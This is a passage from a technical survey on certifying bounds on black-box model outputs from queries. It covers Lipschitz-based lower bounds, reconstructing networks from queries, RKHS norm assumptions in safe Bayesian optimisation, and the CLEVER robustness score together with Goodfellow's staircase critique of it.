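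For one variable and ε = 0.001, the integral is 1,000 for a constant function and about 12 for f(x) = 1 − |x − 0.5|, which falls steadily on both sides of its peak. Both figures leave out L, which affects them equally. The shape of the peak matters even more with many variables. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz (2023), in *Certified Multi-Fidelity Zeroth-Order Optimization*, work out the case of f(x) = 1 − |x|^ν, where the number of queries grows like (1/ε)^(d(1 − 1/ν)). With ten variables and ε = 0.01, that is 10¹⁰ for a rounded peak (ν = 2), compared with 10²⁰ for a constant function. For a pointed peak (ν = 1), the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. A pointed peak with a small plateau on top takes few queries to certify until ε is small enough for the plateau to matter, and many from then on.

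These figures show how the number of queries grows as ε shrinks, but they are too imprecise to set a query budget. For ten variables on the unit cube, the constants in the proofs leave a gap of more than 10³³ between the upper and lower bounds.

The integral also reflects how weak the assumption is. For smooth functions that curve downwards everywhere at a minimum rate, de Montbrun and Gerchinovitz note that some algorithms need only on the order of ln(1/ε) evaluations to find the maximum. Certifying the maximum of such a function can take (1/ε)^(d/2) evaluations, because the certificate must be valid for every L-Lipschitz function, not just the well-behaved ones.

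### Why knowing the model does not help

The lower bound uses the same bumps that prevent certifiers from adapting to an unknown L. Suppose that the assumed constant is L = 2, the smallest valid constant for f is 1, and the certifier's stated accuracy is ε = 0.01. Choose as many inputs as possible such that their outputs are within 0.01 of the maximum and the balls of radius 0.08 around them do not overlap. If there are N balls and at most N − 2 queries, at least two balls contain no query.

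We can place a bump in one of the two empty balls, 0.08 high at the centre and falling to zero at the edge. Its slope is 1, so adding or subtracting it keeps the function within L = 2 and changes none of the query answers. Either way, the certifier returns the same input as the best one, with the same stated accuracy.

- If the recommended input is within 0.04 of the bump's centre, subtract the bump. The output there falls by at least 0.04, while the centre of the other empty ball stays within 0.01 of the old maximum.
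- If it is anywhere else, add the bump. The centre rises by 0.08 and the recommended input by at most 0.04.

In both cases the function's value at the recommended input is at least 0.03 below the maximum, so the claimed accuracy of 0.01 is false. A sound certifier therefore needs at least N − 1 queries, and N is very large for a function with a broad, flat top.

This argument holds even if the certifier knows f. Bachoc and colleagues state that no certified algorithm can beat the bound, "not even if A knows f exactly". An algorithm that knows f needs only one query, at the maximum, if it doesn't have to provide a certificate, but to certify the result it must still query near every possible bump. A certifier that used its knowledge of f to rule out the bump would be assuming much more than L = 2, and under that assumption it wouldn't need queries at all.

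So even if a supplier publishes the model's true maximum, a sceptical user still has to query the model to verify it. The supplier can also publish a good list of inputs to query, which might reduce the number of queries by a constant factor.

### Flat models and exact constants

A constant function is the hardest to certify, even though every point maximises it. The gap to the maximum is zero everywhere, so the integral takes its largest possible value. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1 in the maximum norm, certifying a constant function takes exactly the 5^d queries in the table.

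Fewer queries can be enough for a user who only needs to prove that U is below a threshold. If a model returns 0.3 everywhere and the user wants to prove that no output exceeds 0.9, an accuracy of ε = 0.6 is enough. For L = 2, a covering radius of 0.3 gives this accuracy, which takes 2 queries for one variable, 1,024 for ten, and still about 10²³⁶ for 784.

The bumps fit only if f's own constant is smaller than the assumed L. If the two are equal and f has two or more variables, certification can take very few queries. Bachoc and colleagues give the example of f(x) = L‖x‖ on a ball of radius 1. The first query, at the centre, returns 0, and the resulting envelope is L‖x‖, which is f itself. The second query, at the edge of the ball, where the envelope is highest, returns L. The certificate is then exact after two queries, although the general formula gives at least a constant times (1/ε)^(d−1).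 For one variable, they prove that the lower bound holds even when L equals f's own constant.

The exception has little practical value because the exact constant is rarely known. Relying on it is also risky, since underestimating L even slightly makes the certificate unsound.

### What happens if L is wrong

An overstated L still gives a valid bound, but a looser one. The earlier answers of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at x = 0, 0.55 and 1 certify a bound of 0.9 with L = 2 and 1.45 with L = 4. Additional queries can tighten the bound, but de Montbrun and Gerchinovitz show that replacing L with a larger L′ can multiply the number of queries needed by about (L′/L)^d. Doubling L makes the grid for ten variables 1,024 times as large.

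An understated L produces a false certificate without warning. With L = 0.5, the same three answers give U = 0.5625, but if the true constant is 2, the output could be as high as 0.9. The answers are consistent with L = 0.5 because the steepest slope between any two of them is about 0.22.

Assuming too small a constant also steers later queries away from the inputs that would reveal the mistake. *Every Call is Precious* (2025) proves that lowering the assumed constant can only shrink the set of inputs where the maximum might still be. The three answers leave 80% of the interval in that set with L = 2, but only the part above x = 0.75 with L = 0.5. An algorithm that queries only that part will never find a peak at x = 0.3.

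Shihab and colleagues start with a low guess for the smoothness bound L and double it whenever two answers differ by more than the guess allows. They acknowledge that their certificates are valid only after the final doubling. The user can't tell whether that doubling has happened, because queries alone can't establish that the guess is large enough.

Bouttier and colleagues weaken the assumption, requiring only that f falls away from one of its maxima x* no faster than L allows, so that f(x) ≥ f(x*) − L‖x − x*‖ for every x. This keeps the envelope at x* from dropping below the true maximum, so U is still valid if f jumps elsewhere, as long as the inequality holds. The condition is no easier to check from queries, and a tall spike still violates it if the spike is the maximum.

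### Noisy and approximate answers

Some models do not return f(x) exactly. If each answer is off by at most a known α, the user can add α to every answer before computing the envelope. For example, a score rounded to two decimal places is off by at most 0.005, so the certificate is at most 0.01 higher than it would be with exact answers.

Random noise requires more queries. If f(x) is the average of answers that vary from run to run, a user has to repeat each query and take the mean. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz use (2v/α²) ln(2/γ′) repetitions, rounded up, where v measures the size of the noise, α is the desired accuracy of the mean and γ′ is the allowed probability that the mean is off by more than α. With v = 0.01 (a standard deviation of about 0.1), α = 0.05 and γ′ = 0.001, this gives 61 repetitions, and halving α raises the number to 244. Their algorithm divides a total failure probability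 among all the inputs it might query, so that with high probability all of its certificates are valid at once.

Reaching accuracy ε near the maximum takes on the order of 1/ε² repetitions, so the exponent in the integral rises from d to d + 2. Bachoc and colleagues had conjectured this, and de Montbrun and Gerchinovitz proved that their algorithm achieves it. They left open whether any algorithm could do better on a particular function.

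This kind of certificate bounds the model's average output for each input. If a model returns 0.2 nine times out of ten for an input and 1.0 otherwise, its average is 0.28, and a certificate of 0.3 would be valid even though some outputs are 1.0.

In other cases, the user can choose how accurate each answer is, but more accurate answers require more resources. De Montbrun and Gerchinovitz call this multi-fidelity optimisation. In their example, engineers designing car body panels can run a slow simulation of the metal or a quick one with larger errors. A faster approximation of a learned model would also fit this setting, provided there is a proven bound on how far its outputs can differ from the original's.

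Their version of certified DOO matches the accuracy of each query to the size of the cell. For a cell of width w, it requests an answer accurate to within Lw and adds this error to the score. A more accurate answer would take more work and hardly lower the score, because the output may vary by Lw within the cell. Only small cells get highly accurate queries, and most of these cells lie where f is close to its maximum. For a function with a pointed peak, the total work is close to that of a few queries at accuracy ε. For a constant function, nearly all of the grid's roughly (L/ε)^d queries need that accuracy, so using less accurate answers elsewhere saves very little work.

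## Certificates from other assumptions about the model

A Lipschitz constant limits only how fast a model's output changes, so a certifier has to query near every place where the output could have a bump. Assumptions about the function's shape can rule out most of these bumps, and in the best case one query is enough.

### Increasing, linear and convex models

Suppose that each input consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and that raising any of them never lowers the output. The output is then highest when all of them are 1, so a single query at that input returns the exact maximum. For example, a lender's model might predict a higher risk of default as debt, missed payments and recent loan applications increase. If it returns 0.83 for the highest allowed value of each, no applicant scores above 0.83. For a variable that lowers the predicted risk, such as income, the user submits the lowest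 allowed value instead.

Suppose a user knows that each variable pushes the output in a fixed direction, but doesn't know which direction. The user can find the maximum by starting at any corner, flipping one variable at a time between 0 and 1, and keeping whichever value gives the higher output. This takes d + 1 queries, but it works only if changing any variable always changes the output. For f = x₁x₂, a user who starts at (0, 0) and flips x₁ still gets 0, and so can't tell which way x₁ pushes.

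A linear model also takes d + 1 queries. With three variables, suppose the model returns 0.2 when all of them are 0, and 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 when only the first, second or third is 1. The variables therefore contribute +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2. The maximum is 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.7, at (1, 0, 1), an input the user never queried.

A function is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points. If the model is convex, its maximum over a d-dimensional box occurs at a corner, so querying all 2^d corners gives the exact maximum. Every corner has to be queried, because a convex function can be 0 almost everywhere and rise to 50 at a single corner.

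| Assumption | Queries | 10 variables | 784 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing in every variable | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear | d + 1 | 11 | 785 |
| Convex | 2^d | 1,024 | about 10²³⁶ |
| Lipschitz (L = 1, maximum norm), ε = 0.1 | 5^d | 9.8 million | about 10⁵⁴⁸ |

If the assumption is false, the queries may not reveal it. One query at the top corner cannot contradict the claim that a model is increasing. More queries can refute the claim if they show that raising a variable lowers the output, but by the spike argument they cannot confirm it. The assumption has to be justified by how the supplier built the model. For instance, a network always computes an increasing function if none of its connection weights are negative and each unit applies an increasing function to its weighted sum. Someone with only black-box access has to trust the supplier that the network meets these conditions.

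### Witness sets

Ashtiani and colleagues ask which families of classifiers a user can certify from queries that return only a label. They want to know how often a classifier is vulnerable, meaning that it mislabels an input or would change its label after a small change to the input. The user draws inputs at random and checks each one. A family is certifiable if a fixed number of inputs and queries is enough to estimate the vulnerable share to within ε, with failure probability δ, for every classifier in the family and every distribution of inputs. (Here ε is the error of an estimated share, and the result is not a bound on a maximum.)

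The first example is the family of half-planes, where inputs are points in a plane and a straight line separates the two labels. If the allowed changes form a diamond around the input, with the two coordinates changing by at most 1 in total, four extra queries show whether any of those changes alters the label. Whenever the line cuts into the diamond, at least one corner lies on the other side of the line from the input, so the user queries the input and the four corners and compares the labels. For ε = δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality again requires 738 inputs, which makes 3,690 queries.

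If the allowed changes form a round disc, the same family is not certifiable. However many points of the disc the user queries, one classifier's line can cut off a sliver containing none of them, and another classifier's line, shifted slightly, can miss the disc. Both classifiers give the same answers to the user's queries. If the distribution always produces this one input, the vulnerable share is 1 for the first classifier and 0 for the second.

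Allowing a tolerance γ makes certification possible again. The estimate then only has to lie, to within ε, between the vulnerable share for changes up to 1 and the share for changes up to 1 + γ. A regular polygon fits between the circles of radius 1 and 1 + γ, and its corners can be used in place of the diamond's. Eight corners are enough for γ = 0.1, and 23 for γ = 0.01. The number needed grows like 1/√γ as γ shrinks.

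Tolerance doesn't help with every simple family of classifiers. Ashtiani and colleagues consider the family whose members each assign the label 1 to a single point and 0 to all others. Its VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, is 1, the lowest value for any family with more than one member. A low VC dimension means that a family is easy to learn from random examples. But the point labeled 1 has no width, so no finite set of queries can rule out that it lies near a given input.

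The successful cases all have a witness set. A witness set for an input x is a set of points whose labels determine, for every classifier in the family, whether an allowed change to x can alter its label. When the classifiers are half-planes and the allowed changes form a diamond around x, the witness set is x and the diamond's four corners. Ashtiani and colleagues prove a condition for a finite witness set to exist. The condition concerns the regions, within the allowed changes, that some classifier in the family labels differently from x. If finitely many of these regions are smallest, in the sense that every other region contains one of them, then x and one point from each smallest region form a witness set. In the diamond, the smallest regions are the corners. In a disc, every point on the edge is a smallest region, so there are infinitely many.

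The same idea explains the table above. For increasing functions, the top corner alone determines the maximum, and for convex functions, the 2^d corners do. For Lipschitz functions, no finite set of inputs always determines the maximum exactly, so their certificates have a gap.

### Reconstructing the model

In the linear case, d + 1 queries determine the function, and its maximum can then be calculated. Security researchers have tried to reconstruct neural networks from queries too, because an attacker who can do this can steal a model through its public interface. A certifier could use the reconstructed model to compute a bound.

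Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, study networks with a single hidden layer of k units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, subtracts a threshold and replaces a negative result with 0 (this last step is called a ReLU). The network then adds some of the results and subtracts the others. The user has to know this architecture and upper limits on the size of the weights and thresholds. The algorithm works roughly as follows:

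1. Choose a random line through the input space. Along this line, the output consists of straight pieces, and its slope changes wherever a unit switches on or off.
2. Divide the line into short intervals of equal length. At the midpoint of each one, estimate from nearby queries how fast the output changes in every direction.
3. Compare these estimates for pairs of midpoints. If exactly one unit switched between them, the difference gives that unit's weights.
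4. Use linear regression to find the combination of the recovered units that best matches the network's outputs.

Chen and colleagues show that a much smaller network can replace a cluster of units that are too similar to tell apart. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in d, k, the limits on the weights and thresholds, 1/ε and ln(1/δ).

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared difference between the network and its copy averages at most ε over inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution. To explain why queries cannot do much better, Chen and colleagues give an example of three units that cancel out except in an interval of width w, where they form a small tent. Earlier methods locate changes of slope by binary search, comparing the slope in the middle of a range with the slopes at its ends. Here all three slopes are 0, so the comparison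 doesn't indicate which half to search. Finding the tent takes on the order of 1/w queries.

With large enough weights, the tent can be 50 high and one millionth wide. Even if it sits where inputs are most common, it adds only about 0.0003 to the average squared output. A copy without the tent therefore satisfies the guarantee for ε = 0.001, although its maximum is too low by 50.

The limits on the weights imply a Lipschitz constant, which turns an average guarantee into a worst-case one. If the copy is far off at one input, it must also be off at nearby inputs, which raises the average. But with many variables, a small neighbourhood contains hardly any of the random inputs. Suppose there are ten variables and the difference between network and copy has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If nothing else is known about the difference, ruling out an error of 0.1 at the centre of the distribution, where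 inputs are most common, requires an average squared error below 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Elsewhere, it must be smaller still.

An exact copy would avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues describe two earlier algorithms that recover the weights exactly under extra conditions. One requires the units' weight vectors to be linearly independent, so a network with ten inputs could have at most ten units. The other has somewhat milder conditions and handles two hidden layers. Practical networks often have far more units than these conditions allow. Without any such condition, no limited number of queries can recover every weight.

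*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn ReLU networks with two hidden layers from random Gaussian examples, provided that a cryptographic problem called learning with rounding is hard. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) proves the same for one hidden layer when the examples contain a little noise, under a different cryptographic assumption. Both results concern random examples, and the algorithm of Chen and colleagues shows that someone who chooses the inputs can do more. But the 2022 paper also proves a hardness result for learning from queries. A large enough network can compute a pseudorandom function, whose value at a new input nobody can efficiently predict, even after seeing its values at many other inputs of their choice. These proofs concern computing time, and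 leave open how many queries someone with unlimited time would need.

Two results from 2026 extend what queries can reconstruct, but neither gives a worst-case guarantee. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) covers networks of any fixed depth that are convex in their inputs and use power activations instead of ReLUs. For a network with L layers, the number of queries grows like the width raised to a power of about L², and the result is again a bound on the average squared error under Gaussian inputs. If the network has few inputs, a user who only wants the maximum over a box does better by querying the box's corners, which gives the exact maximum of any convex function. With ten inputs, this takes 1,024 queries.

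*Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (2026) fits a single ReLU unit to a function that may not be one. The average error is at most a constant times that of the best fit, plus ε. When the threshold is known and the weight vector has length 1, the number of queries includes a term min(1/p, 1/ε), where p is the share of inputs that activate the unit. If p is smaller than ε, the algorithm can stop looking for the active region because such a rarely active unit hardly affects the average, but a certifier of the maximum would have to keep looking.

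### Norms of functions

Instead of assuming that a model belongs to a particular family, a user can assume a limit on its norm, a number that measures how large and how rough a function is. The literature mostly uses the norm of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Such a space starts with a kernel k(x, x′), which measures how similar two inputs are. A common kernel equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 along a bell curve as they move apart. The space contains the functions that one can build by adding up bells, each centred on some input and multiplied by a positive or negative weight, and the limits of such sums. For f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), the norm is

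‖f‖ = √(Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ)).

A single bell's norm equals its height. A spike much narrower than the bells has a norm much greater than its height, because building it requires combining bells with large positive and negative weights that nearly cancel.

Suppose the user knows a number B with ‖f‖ ≤ B. If k(x, x) = 1, as for the bell curve, the user can certify without any queries that no output exceeds B. Outputs at x and x′ also differ by at most B√(2 − 2k(x, x′)). This bound is a modulus of continuity, so the user can apply the envelope from the previous section.

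The norm also allows tighter bounds than the modulus. Suppose B = 2, the answer at x₁ is 0.5, and an input x has similarity 0.9 to x₁. The modulus limits f(x) to 0.5 + 2√0.2, or about 1.39, and the norm limits it to 0.9 × 0.5 + 2√(1 − 0.9²), or about 1.32. In the norm's bound, the first term is the prediction of f(x) from the answer at x₁, and the second is B times the uncertainty that remains at x. With more queries, the prediction uses all the answers and the uncertainty shrinks.

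### Sum-of-squares certificates

Woodworth, Bach and Rudi (2022), in *Non-Convex Optimization with Certificates and Fast Rates Through Kernel Sums of Squares*, use kernels in another way to certify the minimum of a periodic function. For a maximum, their method amounts to this:

1. Choose a number U and a function g that is never negative, so that U − f is as close to g as possible. Building g as a sum of squares ensures that it is never negative.
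2. Compute the remainder, U − f − g. If it is zero everywhere, then U − f equals g, so f never exceeds U.
3. Otherwise, write the remainder as a sum of waves (its Fourier series) and add up their heights. The remainder can't be larger than this total, so U plus the total is a certificate.

For f(x) = cos(2πx) + 0.03 cos(10πx), choosing U = 1 and g(x) = 1 − cos(2πx) = 2 sin²(πx) leaves the remainder 0.03 cos(10πx). The certificate is 1.03, which is the true maximum because both waves in f peak at x = 0. Any other non-negative g would also give a valid certificate, so a poor choice only makes the bound looser.

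In a test with two input variables, the gap between the certified bound and the best value found was at most 10% of the function's range for n = 150, and less than 1% for n = 750. Here n is the number of basis functions available for building g, not the number of queries. With one variable, raising n from 25 to 100 reduced the gap from 0.24 to 0.01, for a function with a range of about 1.

The method benefits from smoothness that a Lipschitz constant doesn't capture. If f has m + d/2 + 2 derivatives, where d is the number of variables, and curves away from each of its finitely many optima, the best achievable gap shrinks at least as fast as n^(−m/d). With two variables and m = 4, doubling n divides n^(−m/d) by four. However, the constant multiplying this rate can grow exponentially with d.

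The certificate requires knowing much more about f than its outputs at the queried inputs. Step 3 uses the Fourier coefficients of f, which give the heights of its waves, and a limit on the total height of all the waves that the user leaves out. (A version that samples the coefficients at random requires limits on the derivatives of f instead.) Each coefficient is an average over all inputs, so queries can estimate it, but they can't estimate how much a hidden spike adds to it.

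Woodworth and colleagues knew the coefficients because they built their test functions from waves, using at most 41 coefficients in two variables. Someone who knew that a model contained only those waves could recover all the coefficients from 41 well-placed queries by solving a linear system. The certificate would then depend on the assumption that the model belongs to a known family, the functions built from those waves.

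In *GloptiNets*, Beugnot, Mairal and Rudi (2023) report that the 2022 method is computationally infeasible with more than two variables. They replace g with a model resembling a small neural network, train it by standard methods, and estimate the size of the remainder from a random sample of waves. Their certificates hold with at least 98% probability. For random polynomials, a version with 22,528 parameters achieved gaps of about 0.0003 with three variables in roughly two and a half hours, and 0.003 to 0.005 with four variables in roughly five and a half hours. A specialised polynomial solver was far faster and more accurate on the smaller problems but ran out of memory on the largest.

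GloptiNets also certifies sums of bells, a common form of learned model. It still requires the Fourier coefficients of f and f's norm in an RKHS, because the norm limits the error from sampling the waves at random. A supplier who knows the weights of such a sum can calculate both, but a user with only black-box access cannot.

### The norm bound in safe Bayesian optimisation

Engineers have tried to use norm bounds when tuning machines. In safe Bayesian optimisation, each query is a trial on real equipment, such as running a robot with new controller settings, and the output is a performance score. No trial may score below a safety threshold h, so the algorithm needs a guaranteed lower bound on an input's score before querying it. Reversing the sign of f turns this lower bound into an upper bound.

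The best-known algorithm is SafeOpt (2015). It starts from a few settings known to be safe, predicts f with a Gaussian process, and puts a band around the prediction with a half-width of β times the remaining uncertainty. It queries only where the band, combined with a Lipschitz constant, shows that f is at least h. A valid β is the norm of f plus a term for measurement noise. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation they knew of used a rule of thumb instead, such as β = 2, 3 or 4.

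They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, fitting the band to 10,000 sets of 100 noisy answers for each function. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 cases. The average hides large differences between functions, since the standard deviation was 3,882. They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function, counting the runs that included an unsafe query:

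| How the algorithm set β | Unsafe runs out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 2 | 2,862 |
| From a norm of 2.5, which was too small | 1,338 |
| From the true norm | 0 |

In the last two cases the failure probability δ was 0.01, which would allow about 100 unsafe runs. The formula works if the norm is right, but nobody knows the norm for real equipment. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known ways of expressing an RKHS norm and found none that turns realistic knowledge about a function into a number. Methods based on function values at finitely many inputs generally give only lower bounds on the norm, just as pairs of queries give only lower bounds on L. Choosing a very large B doesn't solve the problem, because the band may become so wide that the algorithm can't prove any new input safe, and engineers have little idea what would count as very large.

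The choice of kernel is a further assumption. If the kernel is too wide, f may not belong to the space, and then no bound B on its norm is valid. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers cannot currently derive a reliable bound on this norm from what they know about their systems.

Their alternative, LoSBO, relies on a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. After an answer y, it treats every input within distance (y − E − h)/L of the queried input as safe. For y = 0.8, E = 0.1, h = 0 and L = 2, that distance is 0.35. If L and E are valid, no query is unsafe, so the guarantee is deterministic. The Gaussian process still guides the choice among the safe inputs, so a bad prediction can waste a query but cannot make it unsafe. SafeOpt's proof that it eventually finds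 the best setting it can safely reach does not apply to LoSBO, although LoSBO explored well in the experiments.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, object that L and E are unknown too, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the norm. That is fair if both L and the norm have to be estimated from queries. But L is a maximum rate of change, which engineers can sometimes derive from physics or a detailed simulation. Assuming a bound L is also weaker than assuming a bound B. For the bell-curve kernel, dividing a valid B by the width of the bells gives a valid L, but a function with a valid L may have no valid B.

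Tokmak and colleagues estimate the norm from the data. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the answers so far, up to noise, and calculates the norm of each. It discards some of the largest norms (nearly 80 at most, with their settings) and uses the largest remaining one as B. A neural network provides a second estimate, which can only raise B. With 99% confidence, the probability that B is at least the true norm is then 90%. After accounting for noise, the probability that every query is safe is about 89%.

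In a test on 200 functions, the algorithm underestimated the norm only twice. It also tuned the controller of a real pendulum over 30 trials, none of which was unsafe. In a simulated example with a true norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe queries when it assumed a norm of 1 and failed to find the best setting when it assumed 25. The new algorithm avoided both problems.

The guarantee assumes that the norm of f and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. The 200 test functions were a favourable case because Tokmak and colleagues built them from randomly placed bells, much as the algorithm builds its random functions. They acknowledge that a real f is fixed and that nobody can sample from the process that produced it, so their random functions express a prior belief about f. A spike in f that the queries miss can violate the assumption without changing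 any of the query answers.

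## Estimating smoothness from queries

Users who don't know a model's Lipschitz constant L can estimate it from queries. Any two queries give a slope, the difference between the outputs divided by the distance between the inputs. Each slope is only a lower bound on L, but a certificate needs an upper bound.

A common remedy is to multiply the largest slope by a safety factor η, such as 2, but no fixed factor is large enough for every model. In the earlier example with answers of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 at x = 0, 0.55 and 1, the largest slope is about 0.22. If the true constant is 2, η has to be at least 9.

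Random queries do especially badly when a model has many input variables. Take a model that returns the first of its 784 input variables, each between 0 and 1, so that L = 1 in Euclidean distance. Two random inputs are about 11.4 apart, and their outputs differ by a third on average, so a typical slope is 0.03. Since the outputs can't differ by more than 1, hardly any random pair has a slope above 0.1, and even η = 10 would be too small. Malherbe and Vayatis prove more generally that, for any function on the d-dimensional unit cube with Lipschitz constant L, a random pair has a slope above tL with a probability of at most 5e^(−cdt²), for a fixed constant c. The number of random queries needed to find a slope close to L therefore grows exponentially with d.

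Pairs of nearby inputs give the local slope, but only in the direction from one input to the other. The steepest slope at a point is the length of the gradient there, and if X is convex, the smallest valid L is the largest gradient length over X. Estimating one gradient takes d + 1 queries, one at the point itself and one after a small change to each of the d variables.

Searching for a steep gradient is still a useful check on a constant derived by other means. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in neural networks, has a constant of 1/4, where an earlier paper had given 1. They also searched numerically for the largest gradient, and the result agreed with the proof. The search alone would have shown only that L is at least 1/4, so the proof was needed to rule out a larger value.

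### Extrapolating from the steepest samples

The steepest of many random slopes falls short of L, but the spread of the steepest values might indicate by how much. In 1996, G. R. Wood and B. P. Zhang used this idea to estimate L for functions of one variable. They relied on extreme value theory, which describes the maximum of many independent random values. As the number of values grows, the maximum, suitably rescaled, can settle into only three families of distributions. One of them, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper end a:

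P(maximum ≤ y) = exp(−((a − y)/b)^c) for y < a.

Here b sets the curve's spread and c sets its shape. Since no slope can exceed L, a user can estimate L by collecting slopes in batches, fitting this curve to the largest slope from each batch, and taking the fitted value of a.

For f(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the gradient is 2x and the Lipschitz constant L is 2. The largest of 1,024 random gradients averages 1.998, and the curve fits the distribution of maxima from many such batches well, so the estimate is close to 2. If the function also has a stretch one millionth wide where the slope is 100, L rises to 100. But with 500 batches, all 512,000 gradients miss this stretch about 60% of the time, and the estimate is again close to 2. Extreme value theory still applies to this function, but the maxima approach their limiting distribution only when a typical batch includes the steep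 stretch, which takes millions of samples per batch.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, applied the method to image classifiers. Their score, CLEVER, estimates how far an image can move before the classifier might prefer a given rival class:

1. Compute the margin, which is the score of the predicted class minus the score of the rival.
2. Draw 1,024 random inputs within a distance R of the image, compute the length of the margin's gradient at each and keep the largest. Repeat this for 500 batches.
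3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the 500 maxima and use its upper end as the estimate of L.
4. Divide the margin by this estimate. The score is the result or R, whichever is smaller.

The score comes from the earlier robustness calculation, with an estimate in place of a known L. With a margin of 1.4 and an estimated L of 2, the score is 0.7. If the estimate is too low, the score is too high, and the classifier looks more robust than it is.

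CLEVER computes gradients by backpropagation, which requires the weights. With only black-box access, one would need d + 1 queries for each of the 512,000 gradients, where d is the number of input values. That is about 400 million queries for a 784-pixel image and about 77 billion for an ImageNet image with 150,528 input values.

The 2018 experiments covered 11 networks, all small by today's standards. For comparison, Weng and colleagues attacked the same images with Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's method, which searches for the smallest change that produces the rival class. The true distance is at most the size of the change found by a successful attack, so a valid score can never exceed that size. The table gives average Euclidean distances, including results for the slope method of Wood and Zhang before any cap at R = 5.

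| Network and rival class | Attack | CLEVER | Slope method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 7 layers, least likely class | 2.38 | 1.26 | 9.95 |
| The same with a bounded activation function | 2.35 | 3.31 | 52.1 |
| Small photographs, one hidden layer, runner-up class | 0.26 | 0.60 | 4.95 |
| ImageNet (Inception-v3), least likely class | 0.63 | 0.52 | not tested |

In the second and third rows, the average CLEVER score is above the average attack, so at least some of the scores are false as lower bounds. Some scores can be false even when the average is below the attack. For Inception-v3 in the last row, the score exceeded the attack on 25% of the images, compared with at most 4% for the other two ImageNet networks. Weng and colleagues point out that the Inception-v3 scores were too high by only a fairly small amount. The slope method did much worse, as one would expect with hundreds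 of variables.

For nearly all images, a goodness-of-fit test showed no significant mismatch between the reverse Weibull curve and the sampled maxima. But the test compares the curve only with the gradients in the sample, so it can't detect a steep region that the sample missed.

### The staircase

Soon after CLEVER appeared, Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed networks on which it fails. The construction takes any network g that is sensitive to small changes and rounds its input up to the next multiple of 1/255. The combined model f(x) = g(h(x)), where h is the rounding step, behaves almost exactly like g, since the rounding only reduces the input to 8-bit precision. But h is constant except at its jumps, so the gradient of f at a random point is zero with probability 1. The estimated L is then zero, and the CLEVER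 score is as high as it can be.

CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep ramp. Suppose there is one input variable and the ramps take up a billionth of its range. The ramps then have a slope of a billion, so the model's Lipschitz constant is finite. If gradients are sampled at 512,000 random points, the chance that at least one point falls on a ramp is about 0.05%.

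Goodfellow adds that every function on a digital computer is a step function, because numbers have finitely many digits. Strictly speaking, only constant functions have a finite Lipschitz constant on a computer. This matters in practice when part of a network saturates, so that its gradient rounds to zero although the output can still change. Goodfellow warns against treating an estimated bound as a true bound, because a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the gradients have vanished.

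CLEVER's developers replied within the year with *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which ignores the staircase when computing gradients. Since the rounded input h(x) is close to x, the method computes the gradient of g at h(x) and uses it in place of the gradient of f. The paper tests this on a 121-layer network and 100 ImageNet images, with two kinds of preprocessing that hide gradients. For the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with each colour channel reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. The preprocessing did not inflate the scores, and all three averages were below the average attack distance of 0.206.

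This correction handles the example but leaves the objection unanswered, because it works only if the user knows that the network contains a staircase and can write down a smooth substitute for it. The user has no such knowledge of a steep region that arises from the trained weights, and randomly sampled gradients can miss that region just as they miss a ramp. Weng and colleagues also describe CLEVER as a white-box tool for network designers, so it is not intended for someone who can only make queries. The same paper introduces a second version of the score, which uses the largest curvature near the image instead of the largest gradient. This version also estimates the maximum from random samples, so it has the same weakness.

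The staircase is less of a problem for a certificate that uses a general modulus of continuity. Rounding moves each input by less than 1/255, so if g has Lipschitz constant L and there is one input variable, ω(t) = L(t + 1/255) is a valid bound for f. At distances well above 1/255, this is only slightly more than Lt. The user still has to get L and the step size from someone who knows how the model works.

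### What later estimators guarantee

Several later methods come with proofs, which hold under conditions that a user cannot check from the queries.

Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, need L to design a safe first controller for a machine whose behaviour they know only from past records. They reject multiplying the largest slope by a factor, which they consider provably unreliable. Instead, they smooth the slopes between pairs of recorded points into a density curve. Their estimate of L is the largest slope at which the curve is still above a small threshold β. As the data grow and β shrinks towards zero, the estimate approaches the upper end of the true distribution of slopes. This equals L only if the region that the data span contains the steepest part of the function. For example, 1.5 sin(q) is steepest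 at q = 0, so it is enough for the recorded values of q to lie on both sides of zero. Someone who doesn't know the function can't tell whether the region contains its steepest part.

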